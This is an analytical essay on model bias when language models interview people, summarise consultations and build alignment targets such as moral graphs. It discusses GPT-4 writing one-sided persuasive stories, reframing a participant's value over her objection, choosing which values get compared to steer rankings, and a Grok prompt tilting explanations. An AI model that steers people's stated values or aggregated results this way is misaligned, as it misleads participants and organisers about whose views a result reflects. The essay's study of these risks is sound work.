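# Model bias when language models collect and combine people's values

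## Where do language models come between people and the result?

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help find out what large groups of people think. They interview participants, reword their answers, sort the answers into themes, write summaries, and predict how people would vote on statements they never saw. Some of these exercises inform government policy, and others help decide how an AI system should behave. In both cases, the organisers want to say that the result comes from the people. Model bias is a shift in the result caused by the model.

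Value elicitation means getting people to state what matters to them in a form that a later step can use. Aggregation means combining many people's statements or votes into one result, such as a summary, a ranking or a set of principles. When the purpose is to shape an AI system, that result becomes an alignment target, which is the text or structure that developers train a model to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) similarly divides the problem into eliciting values, reconciling them and training on the outcome. It defines an alignment target more strictly, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, meaning a score that the model is trained to raise.

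### Why organisers use models

Officials use language models mainly because there is too much to read. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for officials. Traditionally, staff or contractors read a sample of the answers, list the themes, and then go through the rest marking which themes each answer mentions. At the Department for Transport, this step typically uses more than half of a consultation's budget and can take months, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The department's own tool has now processed 200,000 responses. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a local government trial in which a model summarised three planning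 consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

Developers have a related problem because good interviews need interviewers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a tool that holds detailed conversations with large numbers of people and passes the results to its researchers. It offered the tool to Claude's users in December 2025. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, the tool interviewed 80,508 people in seven days, and Claude also classified what they wanted from AI. No team of human interviewers works at that rate. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the economic argument for using models in public deliberation generally. A citizens' assembly usually seats between 50 and 200 people because each extra seat requires more staff time, whereas with a model the cost of one more participant is mostly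 computation.

### A process that can run without one

Polis, an online platform in development since 2012, can collect and combine people's opinions without a language model. Organisers post an open question, and participants reply with short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The votes fill a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and a clustering method then divides the map into opinion groups. Polis lists the statements that set each group apart and those that have support in every group. In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in a Polis conversation. Collective Constitutional AI, a method for writing a model's guiding principles with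 public input, used Polis to collect and rank the principles.

Nothing in that procedure interprets anybody's words. People still influence the result, because organisers write the first "seed" statements and moderators remove statements they consider duplicates. The output is also hard for an outsider to understand. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between the platform's maintainers and Anthropic, estimated that the human analysis takes dozens of hours per conversation. The collaborators wanted a model to do some of it.

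### One statement, five steps

Suppose a consultation asks what an AI assistant should do when someone mentions they have stopped taking their medication, and a retired bus driver named Ruth types: "It shouldn't nag. We nagged my brother for years and all he learned was to lie to us. But somebody ought to know."

The first step is the interview. A model that conducts it chooses each question. With Ruth, it could ask what went wrong with the nagging, which would draw out more about trust, or who ought to know, which would draw out more about safety. Ruth holds both views, but her transcript will emphasize whichever one the model pursued. The model also decides when she has said enough. GPT-4 conducted the interviews when Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans. They call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback.

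The model then rewords the conversation, condensing it into a short text that will represent Ruth from then on, perhaps "Respect people's choices about their own treatment, and keep their trust." This reflects her first two sentences fairly but omits the third. The rewording determines which of her points are kept and whose vocabulary expresses them. Some processes let her edit the draft, which helps if she notices what is missing.

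The model next groups this answer with those of a thousand other people. It decides which statements count as the same, what to call each group, and whether "tell a relative" belongs with "tell a doctor". Consult, the Incubator for AI's tool, consists largely of such decisions. Its official description, *Consult*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out the order. A model labels each response as for or against the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics, rewrites any topic whose wording implies a stance, and assigns topics to every response. Officials can change the themes. Methods of judging similarity that need less computation have their own problem. Small and colleagues tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and found that a statement and its negation had almost identical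 embeddings, so a tool that relied on embeddings alone could group "tell the family" with "never tell the family".

The fourth step is summarising or drafting, because whoever commissioned the exercise wants a page rather than a thousand entries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), for example, tested model-written summaries using 3,000 free-form opinions, 300 for each of ten questions. The model determines whether Ruth's worry gets a sentence, and whether that sentence begins with "many" or "a few". Vague wording can do damage even without an outright mistake. Claude's summary of the Bowling Green data reported that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without making clear which side the group was on. A model can also draft new statements for participants to judge, as the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding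 common ground in group discussions, does. Participants can reject a draft, but they can vote only on the drafts they are given.

Last, a model may predict how people would have voted on statements they didn't vote on. Ruth votes on forty statements and closes the page. In a large Polis conversation, most people vote on fewer than 100 of several thousand statements, so more than 90% of the table of votes can be empty. A model can fill the gaps, including Ruth's, from the votes people did cast. Small and colleagues found such predictions almost perfectly calibrated, so when the model gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. That result is impressive, but it is an average over many votes. The researchers warn that predictions could still be systematically wrong for people whose opinions do not fit the usual ideological packages. Ruth, who dislikes pressure but wants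 somebody told, may well be one of them. The researchers reject using predictions to replace participants.

Few real exercises include all five steps. Consult, for example, has no interview step. In an early trial, Anthropic used a model to interview 1,250 professionals and a separate AI tool to group the transcripts into themes. When several steps run in sequence, later steps can't restore what an earlier one lost. Once the rewording has dropped "somebody ought to know", a check that compares the final summary with the reworded statements won't detect the omission.

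### What counts as model bias

Every step above involves choices, and human facilitators and analysts make the same kinds of choices. To identify model bias, researchers need to change the model or its prompt (the instructions it works from) while keeping the participants and their views the same. If the result then moves in a consistent direction, the movement comes from the model.

The same model with the same prompt may sort the same statements slightly differently on a second run, so a difference between versions counts as bias only if it is consistent. To check this, an experimenter runs each version several times and sees whether the difference keeps the same direction. Variation among runs of the same version is noise. Repeating runs is easy for grouping, summarising and prediction, because the saved statements can be reused. It is harder for interviews, because Ruth cannot have her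 first conversation twice. The experimenter instead has to assign people at random to different interviewers and compare the groups.

If two models share a leaning, swapping one for the other will not change the result or reveal that leaning. If the result does change, the swap alone does not show which version is closer to what people meant. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents a study with a related design, in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used a model in four different ways on the same 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four and concluded that people have to make that choice.

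Why not treat bias as one more source of error, which a bigger consultation would wash out? A worked example shows why that fails. Say that exactly half of a population supports a proposal, and that a model reads each person's written answer and labels it as support or opposition. The model misreads 10% of the opposing answers as support and makes no mistakes in the other direction. Out of every 100 people, 50 support the proposal and the model counts them correctly; another 50 oppose it, and the model counts 5 of those as supporters. Measured support is 55%. In general, if true support is *p*, the model misreads a share *a* of opponents as supporters and a share *b* of supporters as opponents, then

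measured support = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

When half of people hold a view (*p* = 0.5), equal rates of misreading holders and non-holders cancel out, so the estimate stays at 50% however high those rates are. Only a difference between the two rates changes it. When only a few people hold the view, equal rates do not cancel, because there are many more non-holders to misread.

Asking more people does not reduce the 5-point shift. It does reduce sampling error, the chance variation that comes from asking some people and not others, which shrinks with the square root of the number asked.

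| People consulted | Sampling error (one standard error) | 95% range around the measured 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 51.9% to 58.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 54.0% to 56.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 54.7% to 55.3% |

The true figure, 50%, lies outside all three ranges. With 1,000 people it is only just outside, so a cautious analyst might still hesitate to announce a majority. With 100,000, the analyst would wrongly announce one with great confidence. Models are most attractive for large consultations, where analysts are also most likely to mistake a small, consistent misreading for public opinion, because chance is least able to explain it.

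An accuracy figure alone is a poor measure of bias because it doesn't show which way the errors go. DSIT reports that Consult's labels for agreement and disagreement matched those of a senior adviser about 85% of the time, roughly as often as human labellers' did. The mismatches would barely change the total if they were split evenly between the two directions, but could shift it by up to 15 percentage points if they all went one way. Even errors that lean one way may not change the result much. The Incubator for AI found that when reviewers corrected Consult's themes for a consultation on disability benefits, they added 19,047 theme labels and removed only 6,498, so the tool assigned fewer themes than people did. Yet the common themes moved only half a place in the ranking on average.

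### Three things that resemble it

An unrepresentative sample also gives a wrong answer however large it is, but the error comes from who took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 159 countries and 70 languages, but all of its respondents were Claude users. Using a different model to read their transcripts would not add anyone who avoids chatbots. Fake participants cause the same kind of error. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, bots submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a British consultation on vaping in 2023, and almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions. Officials screened them out, and 79.6% of the valid responses favoured restrictions. If the bot responses had stayed in, even an accurate summary would have badly misrepresented the people who took part.

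Official evaluations often use "bias" to mean that a tool is less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The Department for Transport looked for this in its tool and found no evidence of it. That finding is useful, but the model in the worked example would pass the same test if it misread one in ten opponents in every demographic group, and its total would still be 5 points out.

Bias in how a model combines people's views is most likely to be confused with the opinions the model gives when someone asks it directly. Small and colleagues had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements as if it lived there. Its votes matched neither of the town's two opinion groups, but they were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive one. Claude's summaries of the same conversation, though, agreed with the researchers' manual analysis. Answering a question and condensing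 other people's answers are different tasks, and a model might be biased in one and not in the other. It could also decline to take sides when asked and still misread one side's statements more often. A model's stated opinions give a reason to suspect its summaries and suggest which side they might favor, but measuring that bias requires examining the summaries themselves.

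## How could a model's leanings enter a moral graph?

Moral Graph Elicitation uses a language model at nearly every stage, so the model's leanings could affect the result at many points. The method produces a moral graph, a network of short texts that each describe one value. An arrow runs from one value to another when most participants judged the second wiser in a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the graph as an alignment target for chatbots.

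The moral graph's idea of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In his sense, a value is a criterion that people use when choosing and that matters to them beyond the practical side of the choice. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, checking that it is open is only practical, but looking for a room that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value. Single words such as "honesty" are too vague, because one honest person pays attention to the line between fact and speculation while another pays attention to whether their words feel true as they say them. A values card therefore lists what a person pays attention to.

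### From a conversation to a card

In the trial, participants first chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, the user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants typed what ChatGPT should take into account, and GPT-4 interviewed them about their answer. It could ask what good thing a rule protects, ask for a story from the participant's own life, or ask what someone they admire would attend to. GPT-4 decided which of these approaches to use, which remarks to pursue, and when it had enough information about the value to write a card. About 97% of participants got a card, and they could then ask for changes to it.

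The paper's one full transcript shows how much those choices matter. A Christian participant began by writing that abortion is murder, that life is sacred, and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. GPT-4 asked about her experiences and feelings and how the Bible guides her, but not about the baby. It then wrote a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs.

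She approved, but only "as long as the person is a Christian", because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, which is hard to reconcile with a method for training one model for everybody. When it asked whether the card was acceptable as written, she said no. When it then asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The interview ended with the card unchanged.

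Her claim about unborn life had become general support for religious practice, which she had expressly rejected. Some of that shift is deliberate, since the method looks for the values behind people's rules and verdicts. But there was more than one value behind her verdict, and a different interviewer might have written a card about protecting the vulnerable. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happens, or whether GPT-4 leans the same way each time.

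Participants don't always see the card that GPT-4 wrote for them. Before showing someone a new card, the system searches the existing cards for ones with a similar meaning. A model then judges whether two cards express the same value, using criteria such as whether people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. If it finds a match, the participant sees the older card and rates how well it fits. Wording from early interviews can therefore spread to later participants. Ruth, the bus driver who disliked nagging but thought somebody ought to know, might see an existing card about respecting patients' choices and never learn that GPT-4 had drafted one that mentioned telling someone. When the researchers checked these merges with participants afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. That is reassuring about the merges overall, but people can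 accept a card that fits fairly well even if it leaves out the point on which they differed.

### From two cards to an arrow

The next task is to find out which values people consider wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count value B as wiser than value A in some context if people who learn to choose by B no longer need A there, because B captures what really mattered about A or balances it against other concerns. Participants would find that difficult to judge from two cards alone, so the researchers gave them a story.

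A model writes the contexts, which are short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress", and groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another. It then picks a starting card and a destination card, and GPT-4 writes a story that leads from the first to the second.

The paper prints one example in full, for the context "When motivation is an issue". The starting card is "Inspiring Discipline" and the destination is "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first names achievement and personal growth as what both values were really about. It then describes the person's realization that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Next it revises the discipline card item by item, so that "strategies for instilling discipline" becomes guiding people towards their passions. Finally it writes a first-person story whose narrator used to stick to routines and often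 felt "exhausted and uninspired". A chat with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of happy research with no need for discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was the better way to grow.

Each participant read three such stories along with the cards, and said whether the person in each had become wiser (yes, no or not sure). If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow. Software chose the three stories by how closely they matched the participant's own card, so the people who voted on an arrow were not a random sample of the 500.

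PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, then turns the arrows into a ranking. A web page scores well when other high-scoring pages link to it. Here, each arrow counts as a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. In a simple form of the algorithm,

score of a value = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum, over every value with an arrow to it, of that value's score divided by its number of outgoing arrows).

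If arrows run from A to B and from B to C, then A, B and C score 0.15, 0.28 and 0.39, so C wins. C benefits from the vote that placed B above A, even though nobody compared C with A. Klingefjord and colleagues intended this effect, which they compare to filling a unique job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. But mistakes also spread along the chain. If the second arrow were mistakenly drawn from C to B, B would score 0.41 and C would fall from first place to a tie with A for last.

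The choice of ranking made a difference in the trial. Participants who had had or considered an abortion articulated the card "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other, and the researchers treated it as a sign of expertise. As more people took part, the card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in direct votes. The researchers think the graph captured expertise that a simple vote would miss. They may be right, but the card's rise depended on the arrows, which depended on GPT-4's stories. Stories that favoured autonomy could have produced the same rise.

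### What the trial found

The sample matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, and participants took a median of 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the one before it, and left its arrows out of the ranking. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value beside two neighbouring values in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. For comparison, they ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question.

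These are good results for a method that asks strangers about abortion, but they are weaker evidence about model bias. People can approve of a result that a model has shifted, especially if they never see the alternative. The appendix also presents the 89% figure as showing that participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The question doesn't support that claim, because participants could think the outcome was fair and still prefer their own value.

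The near-absence of cycles is also ambiguous. Random answers from participants would probably have produced many cycles, so their rarity is evidence against noise. But a consistent leaning in GPT-4 would also make cycles rare. If GPT-4 had a fixed ranking of all 85 values, and always wrote stories that moved from a lower-ranked value to a higher one and convinced a majority, the graph would have no cycles, whatever the participants had thought beforehand.

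Agreement across party lines raises the same difficulty. *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, emphasises cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than both. (DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the institute's name for the wider project.) These cases show that the stories did not appeal to only one party, but a story that swayed Republicans and Democrats equally would produce the same agreement.

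The report and the later paper also describe the arrows differently. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's report, participants had four possible answers, including that the change was a decrease in wisdom. An arrow was kept only if the answers varied little, and removed if a substantial minority favoured the opposite direction. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, only two failed because people disagreed about the direction. The paper gives three possible answers, a simple majority rule and 100 arrows. Under either rule, the low level of disagreement is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because every story was written to depict someone becoming wiser. A reader who found a story unconvincing could easily answer "not sure" without concluding that the person had become less wise.

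### Why the story is the weakest point

Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias as a limitation and connect it to the stories. They say more work is needed to find out how far participants can be "swayed one way or another by a convincing story".

None of the supporting detail in the astronomy example came from a participant. GPT-4 invented the exhaustion, the friend and the happy hours of research, and arranged them so that discipline failed and curiosity succeeded. The opposite story would be just as easy to write. Its narrator might follow one enthusiasm after another, finish nothing and feel ashamed, until a music teacher insists on half an hour of practice a day. The narrator eventually learns to play a whole piece and realises that curiosity needed discipline to lead anywhere. Many readers would say that this person had become wiser too.

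A participant who says yes to either story is therefore responding to how well the story is told as well as judging the two values. The example also drifts from the original question. The parent wanted help with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, whereas the astronomer is pursuing a hobby with no apparent deadline. A participant could agree that the astronomer had become wiser and still think that the boy needs a routine.

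A hypothetical calculation shows how much difference a persuasive story could make. Five hundred people judging three stories each produce 1,500 judgements, which is at most 15 votes per arrow on average across 100 arrows. The true average would be lower if some judgements went to pairs that never became arrows. The paper's appendix doesn't give the number of votes behind each arrow, so this calculation uses 15 as a generous figure. Suppose 45% of people would call value B wiser than value A without a story, and GPT-4's story raises this to 60%. With 15 independent votes, an arrow needs at least eight. The chance of getting them is about 35% when 45% of people agree and about 79% when 60% do.

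So a 15-point lift would more than double the chance of an arrow that most people would not otherwise support. Recruiting more people would make the problem worse, as with the misread consultation answers. With 151 votes per arrow, the chance of such an arrow would be about 11% without the lift and 99% with it.

Model bias arises when persuasive stories are combined with a consistent pattern in what the model chooses to write. For example, it might write more stories that move from duty to self-expression than the reverse, or write livelier stories when it favours the value they end on. If the model wrote equally good stories in both directions for every pair of values, and the researchers compared the answers, much of the persuasion would cancel out. Measuring the bias therefore means measuring both how much the stories sway people and which direction the model tends to favour.

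Klingefjord and colleagues offer a serious defence of the stories, comparing them to the discussion in a citizens' assembly, where people hear reasons before they vote. Someone who has never considered how curiosity might achieve the purpose of discipline could learn something from the astronomer, and deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds after hearing a good reason. In the trial, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But somebody who disagrees in an assembly can usually reply, whereas participants in the trial heard the case for an arrow from a single narrator whom GPT-4 had designed to make it.

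### The reversed-story experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of the values from the effect of the stories with an experiment. They would take pairs of cards from the graph and randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group reads a story in which someone moves from A to B, another reads a story in which someone moves from B to A, and the third sees only the cards and the definition of "wiser". The first two groups say whether the person became wiser, while the third says whether moving from A to B would make someone wiser. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the stories would explain any consistent difference in their answers.

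The reversed story is the most informative part. Under the researchers' definition, one person can't consistently hold both that B replaces A and that A replaces B in the same context. If participants' judgements were fixed before they read anything, the shares agreeing with the two stories could add up to at most 100%. Any excess is a minimum estimate of how many people would accept whichever story they happened to read. These invented results show how researchers might interpret the outcome:

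| Agree with the A-to-B story | Agree with the B-to-A story | Call B wiser with no story | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 65% | People already favoured B, and the story added little |
| 70% | 65% | 45% | At least 35% would accept either story, so its direction largely decides the arrow |
| 70% | 20% | 40% | The A-to-B story persuaded people and its reverse did not |

The last row would support the comparison with deliberation if the two stories were equally well written. GPT-4 might have written a poor reversed story, so independent readers would need to rate the quality of both. It would also help to have several models choose the direction for the same pairs. If they all moved from discipline to curiosity, that would reveal a pattern across models, and the votes of people who saw only the cards would help show whether participants also favored that direction.

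The experiment wouldn't need to be much larger than the original study. Five hundred people judging three pairs each would provide about 500 judgements in each condition. If we treat those judgements as independent and accept the conventional 5% risk of a false positive, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average lift of 9 points. It would be more likely to miss smaller effects, and it couldn't test every arrow separately.

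Researchers could also question people again later, to see whether their agreement outlasts the story. In a moral graph study, participants could return after two weeks and judge the same two cards with no story attached. Two studies of how conversations with a model affect moral judgements and value priorities show that this kind of follow-up is practical. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two differently programmed models, then tested their judgements without a model two weeks later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's value priorities three times: before a task that some of them did with a model, immediately after it, and after another task done without one.

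The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't appear to have tested whether GPT-4's stories influenced the moral graph. As of April 2026, no title in its list of posts mentions such a test. For follow-up work, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open-source model, according to *Wise AI*, the description of a completed $5,550 grant. That work could help show whether a moral graph makes a chatbot better, but not whether participants would have produced the same graph without the stories.

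The omission matters more because of the institute's hopes for the method. Its 2023 report suggests that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values and arrows to a moral graph for people to check. One condition is that an AI must not be able to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. The reversed story tests that condition. If people accept GPT-4's reasoning in both directions, we could hardly expect them to check the reasoning of a far more capable AI.

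### What the existing safeguards can catch

Klingefjord and colleagues propose replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. This would remove the invented friend and the convenient ending, and participants would judge changes that somebody had lived through. The Christian participant, for example, said that she would once have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. Her story could support an arrow towards religious commitment, but another woman's could support the opposite arrow, and somebody would still have to choose between them. If a model made that choice, or condensed the two interviews into stories of equal length, its leanings could again affect the graph. Showing voters a real story in each direction would be a stronger safeguard, although many pairs of values might have only one story or none.

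Participants can ask for changes to their cards, which lets them correct a plain misreading. The interviewer's questions about past choices also make it harder for a card to include a value that the participant has never lived by. *Our Tech*, an undated page from the institute, claims that its interview double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". But the check is done by the same interviewer that might have suggested the value, and in the published transcript, a participant who objected clearly still ended up with the same card. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper from the same team, raises a related concern about methods that store people's values as ordinary text. After a long conversation with a model, it may be impossible to tell what users would have said themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. The paper favours more structured formats,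 including values cards. The structure makes a card easier to inspect, but a model still fills it in during a long conversation.

Human votes are a stronger check, because GPT-4 cannot add an arrow unless people agree. For example, participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other, so the graph has no arrow between them. Votes can block a story that people find implausible, but they cannot correct for a plausible story that people accepted only because they never saw the opposite one. They also have no effect on pairs that the model never proposed.

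The graph is also traceable, so an auditor can work back from a winning value to the participants who contributed to it. The auditor could also read all the stories and count which kinds of values tend to be the starting point and which the destination, though this would not reveal how people would have voted after a different story. In the published examples, curiosity beats discipline, engaging with one's confusion beats following one's intuition, and the winner in the religion branch is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises personal conscience. All three winners favour personal reflection or exploration. A few examples that the researchers selected themselves can't establish a pattern, and Americans may well hold these views. But if the full set of stories leaned the same way, those pairs would be the first to test with the story reversed.

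## Why would model bias threaten the method itself?

If a persuasive story puts the wrong value at the top of a moral graph, one result is wrong and a better experiment could correct it. Model bias also threatens the reason for using these methods, which is to be able to say where a result came from. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that how we come up with an answer matters, as well as whether the answer is good. GPT-4 could have written 85 sensible values cards by itself, but the study interviewed 500 Americans so that the values would be theirs.

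The argument that model bias defeats this purpose runs as follows:

1. The result has authority because it depends on what people value.
2. The model's choices also affect the result.
3. Those choices lean the same way across all participants.
4. Participants and organisers cannot easily see the lean.
5. So nobody can credit the result to the people alone.

No experiment could establish the premise about authority, because it concerns what makes a result worth accepting. Klingefjord and colleagues explain it with two terms from political theory. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it drew on an appropriate group and counted their input appropriately. It has output legitimacy if its outcomes compare well with those of other processes, look like good compromises and can be checked in some way. Someone who cares only about how well the chatbot behaves could reject the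 premise, and would then object to model bias only when it made the chatbot worse. But that person would have little reason to consult the public except as a source of ideas.

The remaining premises need evidence. The model's choices almost certainly affect the result, since GPT-4 wrote the cards and the stories, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Whether those choices lean in one direction has to be measured. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that models from five families shifted opinions in largely similar directions when they edited people's posts. This makes a lean plausible in other tasks but doesn't show that one exists there.

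A model's lean is hard to see because a participant has one interview and an organiser usually has one run, so neither has anything to compare it with. People are also poor judges of bias that suits them. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions, and participants considered the one that agreed with them unbiased. If the same happens in consultations, complaints will come mainly from people whose side lost, and organisers may dismiss the complaints for that reason.

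The conclusion should be narrower, because no result can be credited to the people alone. Even a Polis conversation depends partly on its organisers and moderators. It is enough to claim that if the organisers had equally good reason to choose another model, and that model would have changed the result in a way that matters, then the choice of model helped decide the result, and no participant voted on that choice. The argument needs its premises about direction and visibility because random variation would tend to average out, and people could accept or correct for a lean they knew about, as they do with a chairman whose politics they know.

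### The power to choose what people compare

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It shows that a person can control an outcome without voting. Suppose three people must decide what a chatbot should do when someone has stopped taking their medication. The options are to respect the person's choice (A), urge them to see a doctor (B) or suggest telling a relative (C). The first voter ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

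Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority goes round in a circle, although each voter's own ranking is perfectly consistent. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
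| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result they like by saving their favourite for the last vote, even when everyone votes honestly and every winner has a majority.

Three people don't often disagree in this way. If each picked a ranking at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle. In the rest, one option beats both of the others and wins whatever the order of the votes. Cycles become much harder to avoid when options differ in several respects. A series of two-way majority votes can then generally lead a group from almost any starting point to almost any other, including outcomes that everybody likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a first version of this result for voters who prefer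 whatever lies closest to their own ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to much weaker assumptions.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a model chooses which values people compare, although the method doesn't hold knockout votes. Suppose majorities would judge values card B wiser than C, A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, but the model proposes only two of these three comparisons. If it skips C against A, the arrows run from C to B and from B to A, so PageRank puts A first. If it skips A against B, B comes first, and if it skips B against C, C comes first. Each time, the winner is the value that would have lost the skipped comparison.

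The resulting graph would also look consistent, because the missing arrow is the one that would have completed the cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles to reveal conflicts over power for which no shared value exists, and they would respond with separate personalised models or an ordinary vote. A model that skipped the last comparison would hide the disagreement that should trigger those remedies.

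The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and the published graph has 100 arrows. Most of the missing pairs were probably not worth asking about, since a value for advising on abortion has little to do with one for helping with homework. But a prompted model made that judgement too, when it grouped the cards. Leaving out pairs can also change the result when there is no cycle. In the simple form of PageRank, a value that would beat every rival stays at the minimum score of 0.15 if the model never proposes it for comparison.

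An agenda-setter's power has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that majority voting pulls strongly towards the centre, so an agenda-setter can move a group towards the centre much more easily than away from it. Plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. An agenda-setter who wants a particular outcome also has to know how people would vote. A model could influence the result without a plan if it consistently treated some cards as comparable and ignored others, but this would steer the result less effectively than a strategy would. The pull towards the centre is less reassuring when the model writes the options as well as choosing among them.

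### Aren't human staff biased too?

Civil servants and facilitators also have leanings, and few people would say that a consultation loses all authority because civil servants read the answers. The usual argument for treating a model differently is that an organiser can employ many different people, whose leanings partly cancel out. Suppose 20 analysts share the work equally, and their leanings are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 5 percentage points. Their combined lean will typically be about 1.1 points (5 divided by the square root of 20). If one model with a 5-point lean reads everything, the lean stays at 5 points.

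This reply depends on the analysts differing from one another. If a shared university background and departmental briefing give them all a 3-point lean in the same direction, hiring more of them won't remove it. Several models might not behave like independent analysts either, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leanings across model families. And unlike a team of analysts, one model can conduct every interview in a consultation and then read the answers to hundreds of other consultations, where separate teams would have made different mistakes.

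A single instruction can have the same reach, because it can tilt the explanations that every user receives. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a button on the social network X that asks Grok, xAI's model, to explain a post. They ran X's published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each, and another model classified the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. Grok supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. One of the prompt's four guidelines told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed that guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, so the audit doesn't establish how Grok treats politics in general.

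The audit also suggests that bias may be easier to find in a model than in a team of staff, provided that organisers publish the prompt and somebody looks for it. Researchers could delete one guideline, run the same posts again and find the cause, which nobody can do with a department's office culture.

A related objection is that the model may represent people better than any alternative the organisers can afford. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and skill at speaking, and leave out many shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Even for people who do respond, the alternative to a model may be a small sample. For example, a department might receive 10,000 answers and be able to pay staff to read only 200, chosen at random. If opinion is evenly divided and the staff make no mistakes, their estimate will have a standard error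 of 3.5 points. A model that reads all 10,000 answers with a 2-point lean will be 2 points out, so it is the better choice.

I think this objection justifies using the model. But over 100 consultations, the staff's sampling errors would fall on both sides, while the model's errors would always favour the same side. The people on the other side would lose 2 points every time, which would give them a grievance that one unlucky result would not. And even if the model were the best option available, organisers would not be entitled to say that the public alone produced the result. They could say that they had used the most accurate method they could afford and that it probably leaned by about 2 points, but only if they had measured the lean.

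### Can participants put it right by approving the result?

The most natural defence of a moral graph is that people who see a result and endorse it give it authority it did not have before. Most participants thought the graph was fair to their value, but they might have endorsed a different graph too.

Suppose two models process the same interviews. One produces a graph with informed autonomy at the top, the other puts guidance from family first, and 85% of participants would call either graph fair. Their approval shows that both graphs are acceptable, but the organisers' choice of model determines which one becomes the alignment target.

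Organisers could instead show participants both graphs and let them choose. Enríquez and colleagues recommend having humans validate what a model writes and offering several options, because a single recommendation tends to anchor people's judgement. A vote between the two graphs would let participants settle a difference that the models had created, but it couldn't restore a view that both models had left out.

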